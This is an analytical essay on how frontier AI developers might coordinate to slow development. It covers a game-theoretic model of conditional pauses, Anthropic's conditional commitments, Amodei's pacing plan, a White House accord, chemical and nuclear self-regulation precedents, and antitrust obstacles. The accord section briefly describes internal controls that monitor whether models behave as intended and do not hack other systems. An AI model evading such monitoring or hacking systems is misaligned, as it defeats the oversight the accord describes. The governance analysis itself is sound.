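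An AI pledge that takes effect only once every frontier developer has joined would let the least cautious one block it. A lower threshold would leave some developers outside the pledge. The Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders by restricting trade with them in the controlled chemicals, which made staying out expensive.

Each developer also has to know what the others are doing. Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B is really delaying, and A pays the expected penalty of 2 only if it betrays a B that kept its word. Delaying is worth 6p to A, and releasing is worth 5p + 4(1 − p). A therefore delays only if

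6p ≥ 4 + p, which means p ≥ 0.8

So A has to be at least 80% sure of B. Embedded evaluators, or chips that report how their owners use them, could give A some of that confidence. In July 2026, staff at frontier developers warned in an open letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier (Fortune, 2026).

### What Anthropic promises if rivals act

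An appendix to Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy contains the company's conditional commitments. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have roughly doubled the rate of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
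| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and to delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

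None of these commitments requires a developer to delay when it is in a close race with one careless rival, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety. The first commitment does not apply because the rival is close, and the second does not apply because the rival is careless.

Anthropic can also carry on when it is uncertain, because the duties begin only when it has clear or strong evidence. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment. It adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that does not commit it to pausing.

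In June 2026, the company's research institute went a little further, writing that Anthropic expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading rivals did the same and could prove it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, noted that the institute's conditions include several well-resourced developers in several countries stopping on the same terms. The statement is a prediction about Anthropic's behavior and does not specify how many rivals would be enough.

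### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, separates what one company can do alone from what requires others. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe, with outsiders confirming it, and doesn't mean halting training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. The second part, from 30 November, added dates and numbers, which Parekh (2026) summarized in *AI*.

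| Step | Has Anthropic adopted it? | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Nothing, though Amodei wants governments to require them of rivals |
| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on improving later models | Yes, as an experiment | A law that would set 60 to 90 days |
| A delay of at least six weeks in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) the next model | Yes, from November to January | Nothing |
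| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | No | Other developers in democratic countries and, for some measures, government support |
| Coordination with authoritarian states | No | Governments, and ways to verify compliance |

Anthropic can still reverse the steps it has adopted, and no outsider is known to have the right to enforce them. Amodei continues to call stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

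Sam Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI staff before the first essay came out, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). After the essay appeared, he promised to match the commitment on evaluators and accepted that the shift toward safety would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* says he later took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and stresses how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree.

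OpenAI published its proposal for limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's second essay. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants developers to agree on those limits together. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since the proposal would stop a developer that couldn't show adequate safeguards, though it won't stop anyone until developers agree on the thresholds.

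Critics of Amodei disagree about what is wrong with his plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is winning the race. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could preserve its lead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the plan is far too weak. In his hypothetical, AI reaches a critical level after six more generations of Claude, so a 14-day wait for each generation would add only twelve weeks.

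### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack other systems.
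2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and no report of it mentions a penalty or an enforcer. It also appears to be unconditional, since the companies accepted the measures whether or not they later become law, and a breach by one doesn't release the others.

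Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Desai (2026) asked in *Schellman CEO* who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but the question is fair.

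OpenAI and Anthropic have complied to some extent. In November, OpenAI presented its four evaluator agreements as fulfilling the accord. Anthropic has METR's team in place, though it had promised this before the signing. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI don't appear to have announced anything comparable by early December, and the regular meetings don't appear to have produced a published standard. Two months is a short time to set up an audit, so the lack of announcements or a published standard is weak evidence of a breach.

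### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By the end of the decade, the American chemical industry's trade association had required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes. For years, members mostly assessed themselves, and the association had no explicit sanctions for poor performance.

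Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on more than 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. They found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. One explanation is that members could benefit from the program's reputation without doing what it required.

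American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every operator joined. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each site about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The federal regulator also tightened its rules in these years, so the drop can't be attributed to INPO alone.

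Shared danger alone can't explain the difference. An accident at one nuclear plant could close them all, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, but the chemical companies had also seen one firm's disaster damage their whole industry. INPO inspected its members and had the backing of a regulator that could shut down a reactor. Most utilities were also local monopolies at the time, so a utility that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to one that spent less.

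The White House accord includes outside audits, as INPO does, but it lacks sanctions, as early Responsible Care did. Its signatories also compete far more fiercely than nuclear utilities did. A closer copy of INPO would need all the frontier developers as members, grades that affect their insurance, and a regulator able to halt a training run.

### When agreeing to slow down is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause could look like one of these, because the developers would be agreeing not to bring products to market.

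Safety may not be a defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a developer's lawyers would still have to worry about triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general.

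A stronger promise carries more legal risk. A developer that pauses on its own has made no agreement. If each developer separately contracts with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact. But the duties that would make a pause credible, which are to notify rivals, verify compliance and punish defectors, also help to prove that an agreement exists.

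Even a public offer can draw an antitrust complaint. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its only rival to collude. Valassis's chief executive had said on an earnings call that the company would end a price war if the rival did too, and the company settled the case. An AI developer's pledge to pause if its rivals do has a similar form, though a very different purpose.

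*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the American government to waive antitrust law for this kind of coordination. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Felstead also opposes a general exemption and prefers a narrow one with conditions. The cleanest solution would be a statute that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because developers that stop to obey a law aren't conspiring. The statute would also bind developers that refused to sign any pledge.

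### Developers outside the agreement

An American statute wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and all six signatories of the accord are American companies. Members of a pact can safely delay only while they stay ahead of everyone outside it. If the nearest outsider is nine months behind, a six-month delay cuts their lead to three months, and a second would put them three months behind. Amodei therefore combines his plan with export controls meant to slow China down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

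### "Only if others do"

A conditional promise requires nothing of a developer if the condition is never met, so the developer can take credit for being willing to stop without slowing down. If every developer makes the same promise and waits for the others, none of them will stop.

Amodei argues that a company can change what its rivals do by acting first, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so draws its rivals into both races.

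Recruiting may spread practices that require little sacrifice, but it is unlikely to spread a long pause. To encourage one, a developer could pause first for a limited time and continue only if others match it. In the earlier example, A loses 4 by delaying alone for one quarter. If B then joins and both keep delaying, A gains 2 in each later quarter, or 16 over two years. Going first is worthwhile if A thinks there is more than a 25% chance that B will join and both will keep delaying. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining could serve as such an offer if the company stated which rivals would have to match it, by what date, and how much longer it would then wait. A government could deliver the offer, which would lower the antitrust risk.
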